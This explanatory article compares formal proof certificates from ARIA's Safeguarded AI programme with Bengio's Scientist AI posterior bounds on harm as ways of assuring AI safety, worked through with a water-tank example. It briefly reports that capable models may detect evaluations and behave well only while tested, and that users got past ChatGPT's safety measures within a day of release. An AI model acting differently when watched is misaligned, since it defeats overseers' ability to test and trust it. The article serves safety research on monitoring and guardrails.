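# Formal proofs and calibrated probability estimates as assurance that an AI system is safe

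## What are the two kinds of assurance?

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers do this for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and often present the result as a safety case, a structured argument from the evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe enough. For AI systems the evidence has come mostly from testing, and researchers in two programmes are seeking stronger evidence. One programme, guaranteed-safe AI, aims to prove mathematically that an AI system cannot cause a specified harm, or that the probability of it doing so is at most a stated limit. The other, Scientist AI, aims to build a predictor that estimates how likely each action is to cause harm, so that a simple check can block actions whose estimated risk is too high.

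### What testing leaves open

Before releasing a model, developers run tests and bring in red-teamers, people who try to provoke the model into bad behaviour. If they find something dangerous, the developer knows there is a problem, but if they find nothing, the developer learns much less about whether the model is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months. Users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

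Part of the difficulty is that ruling out a low failure rate takes a very large number of tests. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, independently. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still pass that test about 37% of the time.

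The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the million test miles would then no longer represent real traffic. Attackers look for inputs that no tester tried. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, worries that a capable AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends. There is already experimental evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust to it, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for its own approach. More tests of the same kind would not solve any of these problems. Bengio still thinks the law should require testing, but he doesn't think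 testing is sufficient.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

David "davidad" Dalrymple wrote the 2024 paper from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with sixteen co-authors. Many of them are academics in machine learning and formal verification, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. The research teams in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also include experts in formal verification, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page.

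The approach has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification is a precise description of which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier is a procedure for checking whether the system, or a single action, meets the specification under the world model.

An example small enough to work out by hand shows how the two kinds of assurance work together. An AI controls the inlet valve of a 1,000-litre water tank. Once a minute, it reads a gauge and decides whether to open the valve for the next minute. People draw water from the tank, which can only lower the level. In this example, harm means the tank overflowing.

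For the world model, an engineer writes down that an open valve adds at most 20 litres a minute, that a closed valve adds nothing, and that the gauge is accurate. The safety specification is that the volume never exceeds 1,000 litres. Suppose the AI opens the valve only when the gauge reads 980 litres or less. At 980 litres, a minute with the valve open brings the tank to at most 1,000, and above 980 the valve stays shut. A minute that starts without an overflow therefore ends without one, and so does the next. If the verifier writes this argument out so that a simple program can check every step, the result is a proof certificate.

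Without the world model, the verifier could still prove that the software never sends the "open" command at a reading above 980, but that proof would cover only the software's inputs and outputs. Whether the floor stays dry depends on pipes and water pressure, so the verifier needs a world model to connect the command to the outcome. But the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each proposed action instead of the network that proposed it.

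Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal definition. The AI's policy π is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to the policy and world model together, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a permissible range. The world model returns a set of distributions rather than just one because some things are hard to assign probabilities to. For example, the engineer doesn't have to guess how often people will fill a bucket from the tank. The model can allow any pattern of use, and the proof then has to hold for all of them.

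Under the definition, the world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and err on the side of pessimism where feasible. This is fairly easy for a tank, but for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, someone would have to define "harmful" and then model the lives of the people who take the advice. The paper acknowledges how hard that is.

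### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The project's founding paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness, and argues that the dangerous kind of AI needs all three. It proposes keeping the intelligence, restricting the affordances and leaving out the goals.

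The remaining system is a predictor that receives a question and returns a probability, with no preference about the outcome. This matters in a safety device because a predictor that preferred a particular outcome could skew its estimates to bring it about.

In the 2025 design, one component generates theories about the world and another, the inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions. (Its designers call the first component a "world model", using the term more loosely than above.) A later overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator that assigns probabilities to them. The generator is allowed to produce misleading arguments, provided the estimator evaluates them without bias.

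Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. The developers rewrite the training text so that a sentence such as "the Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat". The rewritten sentence is true whatever the Earth's shape, and the predictor has to infer the shape from all the evidence. The developers also give the predictor no feedback about what happens in the world after a prediction, so training cannot reward predictions for their effects. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that, under further assumptions, such training rarely yields a dangerous predictor. LawZero is still building the system.

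The predictor serves as a guardrail at run time. When another AI proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. LawZero's *Research* page lists guardrails and oversight for AI agents among the uses the organisation expects. The 2025 plan is to first fine-tune an existing language model for this job, and later train a Scientist AI from scratch.

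### From theories to a probability of harm

A theory here is a complete candidate explanation of the data that also predicts how likely harm is. One theory about the tank, "steady supply", is that an open valve always adds 20 litres a minute. Another, "surging supply", is that it adds 20 litres in most minutes, but in one open minute out of ten, at random, a pressure surge makes it add 40.

The prior is the probability each theory has before the data come in. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues favour a prior that gives shorter theories higher probability. Each additional bit a theory needs for its description halves its prior probability, so ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. If "surging supply" needs three bits more than "steady supply", the odds start at 8 to 1 in favour of "steady supply".

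The gauge then rises by 20 litres in each of eight minutes with the valve open. This result was certain under the steady theory and had a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, under the surging theory. Each theory's posterior is its prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the data, rescaled so that the posteriors add up to 1. The odds are now 8 to 0.43 in favour of the steady theory, so the surging theory has a posterior of about 5%.

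The gauge reads 970 and the AI proposes to open the valve. Under the steady theory, the tank holds at most 990 litres at the end of the minute, and nothing spills. Under the surging theory, there is a 10% chance of a surge to 1,010 litres. The posterior predictive probability of harm is the average of the two theories' harm probabilities, weighted by the posterior, which is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.5%. Bengio and his co-authors prefer this average to the output of ordinary training, which can settle on a single explanation that fits the data even when another fits equally well and predicts a disaster.

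Whether anyone should trust such numbers depends partly on calibration. A predictor is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other values. A predictor can be calibrated without being very useful. For example, a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. According to the 2025 paper, a model may also be well calibrated about what people will write and still be a poor guide to what is true. The training text is rewritten to address this problem.

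### Three different claims about one action

Opening the valve at 970 litres now has several numbers attached to it, and it is easy to take one for another.

The proof establishes that an overflow is impossible (probability zero) in the engineer's world model, where an open valve never adds more than 20 litres. A proof can also establish an upper bound above zero. If the world model includes a valve that fails to close with a probability of at most one in a million each minute, the verifier can prove that the chance of an overflow in any one minute, starting from a tank that has not overflowed, is at most one in a million. Later observations can show that the world model was wrong about the tank, but they cannot refute such a theorem.

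The 0.5% is an estimate from data and would change with new data. A single surge would rule out the steady theory, and the estimate for opening the valve at 970 would rise to 10%. The estimate also depends on the prior, which two competent engineers could disagree about.

An upper bound is a more limited claim, that the true probability is no higher than the figure given. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the true theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' harm probabilities, the member who is right may be outvoted. Taking the highest probability avoids this, since the true figure cannot be higher. In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the cautious bound is the highest harm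 probability given by any theory that the data have not made implausible. For the tank it is 10%, provided that a theory with a posterior probability of 5% still counts as plausible.

A guardrail with a 1% threshold would let the AI open the valve if the guardrail used the average, but not if it used the cautious bound of 10%. Neither policy is obviously right. The bound does not mean that one such action in ten will cause an overflow, and a guardrail that always acts on the worst plausible theory may block a lot of harmless work. The committee argument also works only if the true theory is on the committee, and the theorems behind it have a corresponding condition.

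Readers also can't tell from the term "upper bound" how a figure was obtained. The one in a million above is an upper bound that the verifier proved within a world model. The 10% is an upper bound only if the true theory is among the plausible ones. Any realistic Scientist AI would use a neural network to approximate the posterior, which produces only an estimate of an upper bound. That estimate can be too low, in which case it is not an upper bound.

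### How far the proposals overlap

The two approaches overlap. Bengio, the founder of Scientist AI, is also the third author of the guaranteed-safe paper, which lists his research agenda among its central examples. The paper's definition is broad enough to cover that agenda. Where no proof is available, or nobody can define the harm formally, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided the estimate converges as computation grows. Bengio hopes to supply something close to this, and he stresses that his estimates would approach the true posterior with more computing power, without needing unlimited data.

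In the 2024 committee paper, Bengio and colleagues replace the guaranteed-safe scheme's world model with a posterior over theories, its safety specification with a yes-or-no variable for harm, and its verifier with a check that the bound on harm is below an acceptable level. The developer can write the specification as an English sentence instead of in a formal language, because the posterior also covers uncertainty about what the sentence means.

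The important contrast is therefore between two kinds of evidence. A proof certificate is finished once a program has checked it, and all the remaining uncertainty is in the world model. An estimate that converges with more computation may still be far from its limit when someone has to decide about the valve, and knowing that it converges is not enough to tell how far. Dalrymple and his co-authors do not require a known rate of convergence in their definition, but on their scale of verifiers a strong guarantee needs at least that.

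## What does a proof certificate guarantee?

A proof certificate establishes a mathematical statement about a world model, and somebody has to choose that statement first. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of the ARIA programme with that name, wants developers to deploy an AI system only after proving a statement of this form:

for every C in I: P(unsafe trajectory | C) ≤ p

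Here C is an initial condition, the situation in which the system starts work, and I is the set of initial conditions that the proof covers. A trajectory is the sequence of states that the world then passes through. The probability P comes from the world model, and p is the highest risk that someone has decided to accept. If p is zero, the statement means that harm is impossible in the world model.

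The words "for every" make this different from the result of an ordinary evaluation, which uses a finite set of questions to estimate how often a model gives an unsafe answer. A model that fails on one rare prompt can still have an excellent average. The formula is false if even one starting condition in I has a risk above p, so if the formula holds, an attacker who picks the worst condition in I still can't push the risk above p. But it covers only the conditions in I. If I contains only tanks that hold 950 litres or less at the start, the formula doesn't apply to a tank that someone has already filled to 990.

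The word "unsafe" also needs a definition. An example in the 2024 plan requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI's control leads to harm for someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The verifier compares two runs of the world model with the same random events, one with the AI in control and one without. Under this definition, a hospital system doesn't violate its specification every time a patient dies of an incurable illness. An AI that fails to prevent a harm doesn't violate the specification either, and whether that is acceptable depends on the job.

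### Proving that something never happens

The set I is usually infinite and trajectories can go on forever, so a verifier can't check every trajectory individually. The standard solution is an inductive invariant, a property of the state that is true of every initial condition, false of every unsafe state, and preserved by every step the world model allows. Since the property holds at the start, it holds after one step, then after two, and after every later step.

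Take the water tank again, with a slower controller. Water now flows in at no more than 10 litres a minute while the valve is open. The controller reads the level every ten minutes, closes the valve if the reading is above 850 litres, and otherwise opens it. The safety specification is that the level never exceeds 950 litres.

Suppose the level at some reading is at most 950 litres. If it is 850 or less, the valve is open for the next ten minutes, which adds at most 100 litres, so the level stays at or below 950. If it is above 850, the valve is shut and the level can't rise. Either way, the level stays at or below 950 up to and including the next reading, where the same argument applies again. "At most 950 litres at a reading" is therefore an inductive invariant, and the level never exceeds 950.

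A property can be true at all times without being inductive. Suppose the verifier works minute by minute instead of reading by reading. "At most 950 litres" is still true in every minute. But a tank with exactly 950 litres, an open valve and five minutes until the next reading satisfies this property, and a minute later it may hold 960 litres. The controller never lets the tank get into that state, but the property alone doesn't exclude it. The verifier needs a stronger property: either the valve is closed and the level is at most 950 litres, or the valve is open and the level is at most 850 litres plus 10 for each minute since the last reading. Every step preserves this property. It takes only a moment to find, but finding suitable invariants for a large program can take experts years.

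The same kind of argument also works when the verifier checks individual actions instead of the whole controller. In a design that Dalrymple describes, the invariant is that a simple backup controller could still very probably bring the system back to safety, and the certificate for an action shows that this will be true afterwards. If the verifier can't find a certificate in time, the backup takes over, and the certificate from the previous step shows that it can very probably recover. In the tank example, the backup would just close the valve, and the AI could use any rule for opening it, so long as ten more minutes of inflow would leave the level at 950 or below.

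### Proving that something is unlikely

Real valves sometimes stick. Suppose that each command to close the valve fails with probability at most 1 in 10,000, whatever happened before, and that a failed command leaves the valve as it was.

When the reading is 850 litres or less, the controller sends no closing command, and the earlier argument applies. When the reading is above 850, the controller sends a closing command, which works with a probability of at least 0.9999, and then the level can't rise. If the command fails, the valve may stay open for another ten minutes and let in up to 100 litres, so a tank at 950 could reach 1,050. So for any tank at or below 950 when the controller sends a closing command, the probability that the level exceeds 950 before the next reading is at most 1 in 10,000. The true probability may be much lower, because the valve may already be shut, or people may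 draw enough water to make up for the inflow. The bound applies to a single command, and the total risk over many commands is larger.

For more complicated systems, the counterpart of an invariant is a supermartingale certificate. It is a function V that gives every state x a score, and it has to meet four conditions:

1. V(x) is never negative.
2. V(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. V(x) is at most p in every initial condition in I.
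4. From any safe state x, the average score after the next step is at most V(x), under every probability distribution that the world model allows.

If V meets all four, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p. To see why, imagine stopping the clock as soon as the system becomes unsafe. By the fourth condition, the average score after n steps is no higher than the starting score, which is at most p. Every run that has become unsafe contributes at least 1 to the average, and no run contributes less than zero. The share of unsafe runs therefore can't be greater than p. This holds for every n, so it holds for all time. (A supermartingale, in probability theory, is a random quantity that never increases on average.)

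For a single closing command, the score V can be 0.0001 before the command, 0 if it works and 1 if it fails. The average score afterwards is at most 0.9999 × 0 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001, as the fourth condition requires. An invariant is the special case where p is zero, with V equal to 0 wherever the invariant holds and 1 everywhere else.

The method becomes more useful when a system runs for an unknown length of time. Suppose an engineer drains a tank for repairs while the inlet leaks. In each ten-minute period, the level falls by 10 litres with probability 2/3 and rises by 10 litres with probability 1/3. The tank starts at 850 litres, the job ends when it is empty, and the engineer wants to know how likely the level is ever to reach 950 litres. Let the score V be 1 at 950 litres and halve with every 10 litres below that. A rise doubles the score and a fall halves it, so the average score after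 one period is (1/3 × 2V) + (2/3 × V/2) = V. At 850 litres the score is (1/2)¹⁰, so the chance of reaching 950 litres is at most 1 in 1,024, however long the job takes. To support a similar figure with 95% confidence, testing would need about 3,000 drainings in which the level never reached 950 litres. However, the proof assumes that the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 are correct.

Nobody could write such a function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann expects to train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Finding a good V is hard, but checking a candidate is much easier, so untrusted AI can search for V and a small, trusted program can check it. The check has to show that the conditions hold in every state, because checking only a sample of states would be another test.

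### Every assumption in the tank proofs

The proof that the level never exceeds 950 and the bound of 1 in 10,000 per command depend on these assumptions:

- The tank holds at most 950 litres at the first reading.
- An open valve lets in at most 10 litres a minute.
- A closed valve lets in nothing, and stays closed until the controller opens it.
- No water gets in any other way, for example from rain or a hose.
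- The gauge shows the true level.
- The controller reads the gauge at least every ten minutes and never stops running.
- The software sends a closing command at every reading above 850 litres, and never an opening command.
- The valve moves instantly.
- For the first proof, the valve obeys every closing command. For the second, each closing command fails with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, whatever happened before.

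A verifier can prove the assumption about the software's commands from the program itself. The others are mostly about pipes, gauges and clocks, and somebody has to justify them by measurement or inspection. Some are easy to overlook, such as how quickly the valve closes. If it takes 30 seconds, up to 5 more litres come in and the level can reach 955 litres.

The failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would normally come from tests of similar valves, so the formal proof depends on a statistical estimate. The proof shows what follows from that estimate but can't make it more accurate. Anyone who relies on the certificate must also trust the program that checked it.

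### How strong a guarantee is

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, which allows comparison between systems |
| 3 | Test templates that a program fills in at random |
| 4 | Fuzzing, in which a program generates new inputs in response to the system's behaviour |
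| 5 | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same, with the most worrying areas first |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

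They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Below level 8, a developer who stops the search can't tell how much is left.

World models have a separate scale, from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose internal workings nobody can see. At level 2, machine learning generates causal models, and the developers check that it assigns enough probability to models that human scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning roughly that it covers everything physics allows. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

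Few specifications about physical outcomes can meet Level 5, although it looks like the best option, because they fail in some possible worlds, such as those where the pipes burst. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within one system, treating components such as sensors most rigorously and using weaker models for social phenomena.

A high grade on one scale doesn't make up for a low grade on the other. A verifier at level 9 could prove a theorem about a level 1 simulator, and nobody would know how the theorem related to the world. The tank proof is short enough for level 10. Its world model is harder to grade. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand to reach level 4 or 5, but as their scale is worded, the tank model would be at level 3 until someone derived the limit of 10 litres a minute from the physics of the pipe.

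### What has become cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that strong guarantees were very expensive even for simple properties of software, because the work required rare specialists. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

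In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

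The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that each test program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. In the formula, I is the set of all inputs under 64 megabytes and p is zero. This moved the tests from level 4 or 5 to level 9 on the scale of verifiers.

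While working on the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow, a common kind of security hole, in the widely used library libexpat. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

The proofs are long, totalling 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). OpenNET reports that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. By comparison, Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Having a machine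 write the proofs spares people that work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are unusually well suited to it because a proof checker rejects any nonsense they produce, and the model then has to try again.

The comparison with seL4 makes the new proofs look somewhat stronger than they are. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much stronger than proving that a program doesn't crash. A library can pass all of its no-crash proofs and still return wrong answers. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. Claude could not prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. Even so, going from decades of expert labour to a few weeks for 123 libraries is a very large change.

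Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a computer-checked version of the theorem's proof in just under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. A separate program compared the statement they had proved with the one in Mathlib, a standard library of formal mathematics, and confirmed that the two matched.

### What has not become cheap

For the safety of an AI system, there is usually no agreed statement to compare with. Mathematicians, by contrast, settled long ago what Fermat's Last Theorem states, and the fuzz tests already had a definition of failure. The world model for the libraries was unusually easy to get because people designed the processor and wrote down how it should behave, whereas nobody has written a comparable description of how a power company's customers behave.

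*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for the verification company Runtime Verification, describes the same limit in ordinary software. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a Claude model to formalise one of Anthropic's software packages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

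Ammann reaches the same conclusion in the 2026 plan. When AI agents write proofs in bulk, trust depends mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully. AI can help by drafting models and suggesting edge cases. It can't settle how much risk the people affected should accept, and Ammann wants them to take part in that decision. She also leaves open how much AI agents can help, since this depends on how reliable and well aligned they turn out to be.

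### How ARIA changed course

The effort needed to produce proofs changed quickly during ARIA's programme, and the research funder responded to the change. The 2024 plan had three parts. The first would build a language for world models, specifications and certificates, along with a proof checker. The second would adapt frontier AI models (the most capable available) to write the world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could certify. The third would apply the result in at least one physical or industrial setting, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA began with a £3.5 million funding call for the first part (ARIA, 2024).

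Dalrymple's larger, political aim was to show that AI with quantitative guarantees could be ready within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In his simplified model of the competition between AI developers, it would be rational for them to agree to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards if the wait were short enough and the value in the meantime high enough.

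For the second part, ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, up to five teams received money to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, close to the application deadline.

Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. He had already concluded that ARIA probably would not have selected anyone. ARIA instead decided to widen the toolkit to cover software and hardware as well as physical control systems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power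 grids, water systems and other infrastructure. He expected society to change sooner than he had previously thought, and information technology offered faster feedback.

Less than a year later, a model trained without ARIA funding wrote the proofs for the 123 libraries. The proofs support Dalrymple's forecast as it applies to writing proofs, but they are much weaker evidence about writing world models of physical systems, which was also part of the cancelled work.

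ARIA then also dropped the next phase of the third part, which was meant to put AI into physical and industrial settings. The plan had been to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA dropped it because it assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and that assumption had proved wrong. Projects already under way could finish, including one that has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from before its launch, took over as director.

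In her plan of May 2026, she moves the £18 million to the toolkit and gives up on timely international agreement about safeguards, which she considers less likely than before. The new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. ARIA has since committed £22 million of the programme's £59 million to eight cybersecurity projects. It is also inviting further teams to build software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions, and a separate team will try to break it.

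This changes what most of the proofs are about. The formula in the 2024 plan bounds the harm from an AI system acting in the world, whereas a proof about a firewall bounds what can go wrong with software that an AI may have written, regardless of the AI's goals. The software problem is easier and solving it would be valuable, but this work leaves the original question largely untested. Ammann still intends to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

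## What does a posterior bound on harm guarantee?

A posterior bound starts from a list of theories, one of which is true, rather than from the single world model used in a proof certificate. The goal is to find a number at least as high as the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory is true. In the committee of wise theorists, where every member's theory fits the data equally well, the highest harm probability given by any member's theory is such a number. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) extends the idea to theories that fit the data unequally well.

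It is hard to decide which theories a guardrail should ignore. It will block almost everything if it ignores none, because under some far-fetched theory the next turn of the valve will burst the pipe. But if it ignores implausible theories, it may ignore the true one, and then its bound can be too low. The theorems limit how often the guardrail ignores the true theory.

The posterior bound on harm rests on the assumptions that the list of theories is finite or countable, that the true theory is on it with a prior above zero, and that a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The bound applies even if nobody has observed any harm, as long as each theory gives a probability of harm for each action.

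### Independent data

In the easier case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The posterior of the true theory then tends to 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it is higher than the posterior of any other theory.

Now multiply each theory's posterior by the harm probability it gives to the proposed action, and call the theory with the highest product the cautious theory. By Proposition 3.3 in the paper, the cautious theory's harm probability is, from some point on, at least as high as the true theory's. The proof is short. Because the cautious theory has the highest product,

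posterior(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(true) × harm(true).

Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the posterior on the right is at least as large as the one on the left, so the inequality can hold only if harm(cautious) is at least as large as harm(true).

The proposition gives no way to tell when that point has come. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 and give harm probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.5. The products are 0.00009, 0.00099 and 0.0005. The second is the largest, so the rule reports that theory's harm probability, 0.01. If the third theory is true, the real probability is 50 times higher. More data would eventually correct the estimate, but someone might open the valve before then.

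The time the true theory needs to overcome a lower prior probability depends on how much its predictions differ from its rival's. Suppose the supply surges in 10% of open minutes and the rival theory predicts 5%. The natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory then rises by about 0.02 per open minute on average, so overcoming prior odds of 8 to 1 against it takes about 100 open minutes.

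Assuming independent observations is also unrealistic for a guardrail, because an AI's earlier actions affect what it observes later. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer a theorem with fewer assumptions for safety-critical decisions.

### Data that depend on the past

Without independence, the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the posterior does not grow on average.

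Consider again the two theories of the water supply, "steady" and "surging". Suppose the surging theory is true and has a posterior of 5%, so the inverse of its posterior is 20. In nine minutes out of ten there is no surge, which slightly favours the steady theory. The surging theory's posterior then falls to about 4.5%, and the inverse rises to 22.11. In the remaining minute there is a surge, which the steady theory rules out, so the posterior and its inverse both become 1. The average inverse after one minute is 0.9 × 22.11 + 0.1 × 1 = 20, the same as before.

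This works for any set of theories. Let b be the probability that the true theory gives to an observation, and a the average probability that all the theories give to it, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's inverse posterior by a/b. The average of this factor is the sum of a/b times b, the outcome's real probability, over every outcome that can happen. The b's cancel, leaving the sum of a over those outcomes, which is at most 1 because the values of a for all outcomes add up to 1.

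The inverse posterior is therefore a supermartingale, like the score V in a supermartingale certificate, and the same argument applies. Multiplying it by δ times the true theory's prior gives a quantity that starts at δ, is never negative and doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes it as a generalisation of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. Ville's inequality extends that limit from a single moment to all moments together.

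So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse posterior to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, anyone could make money on average by buying the share and selling it if it rose that far.

No general theorem could guarantee much more. In an example from the paper's appendix, two theories disagree only about the first observation. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 1% under the true theory and 100% under the rival. That outcome will still occur one time in a hundred. When it does, if the true theory's prior was small, its posterior falls to about a hundredth of that prior and stays there, because later observations can't distinguish the two theories. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*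 (2022) also describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice.

### The plausible set

To turn this into a bound on harm, the guardrail needs a rule for which theories count as plausible. The rule has one parameter, α, between 0 and 1. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all others at least as probable.

Suppose the AI proposes to open the tank's valve for a minute, and three theories remain:

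| Theory | Posterior | Probability of overflow | Posterior divided by running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound valve | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 |
| Worn valve | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 0.091 |
| Faulty gauge | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 / 1.00 = 0.01 |

With α = 0.05, the set contains the sound valve and the worn valve, and the cautious bound is 0.01, the highest harm probability in the set. Lowering α to 0.005 adds the faulty gauge and raises the bound to 0.5.

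Now choose α below δ times the true theory's prior. By Ville's inequality, the true theory's posterior then stays above α for ever, with probability at least 1 − δ. The combined posterior in the rule can't exceed 1, so a theory with a posterior above α is always in the set. And if the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one. This is Proposition 4.5:

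If α < δ × prior(true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm under any theory in the plausible set.

If the three tank theories began with equal priors of 1/3, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 85% for α = 0.05 and at least 98.5% for α = 0.005. The paper also gives a simpler bound that needs no set: the highest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With δ = 0.01, this bound is 1.5 for the tank, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

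The 85% describes the rule before any data arrive. If the gauge is faulty, there is at most a 15% chance that the data will ever be misleading enough to push that theory out of the set. Once the data have arrived and the faulty-gauge theory has a posterior probability of 1%, someone who trusts the prior would also be correct to say that the bound of 0.01 has a 1% chance of being too low.

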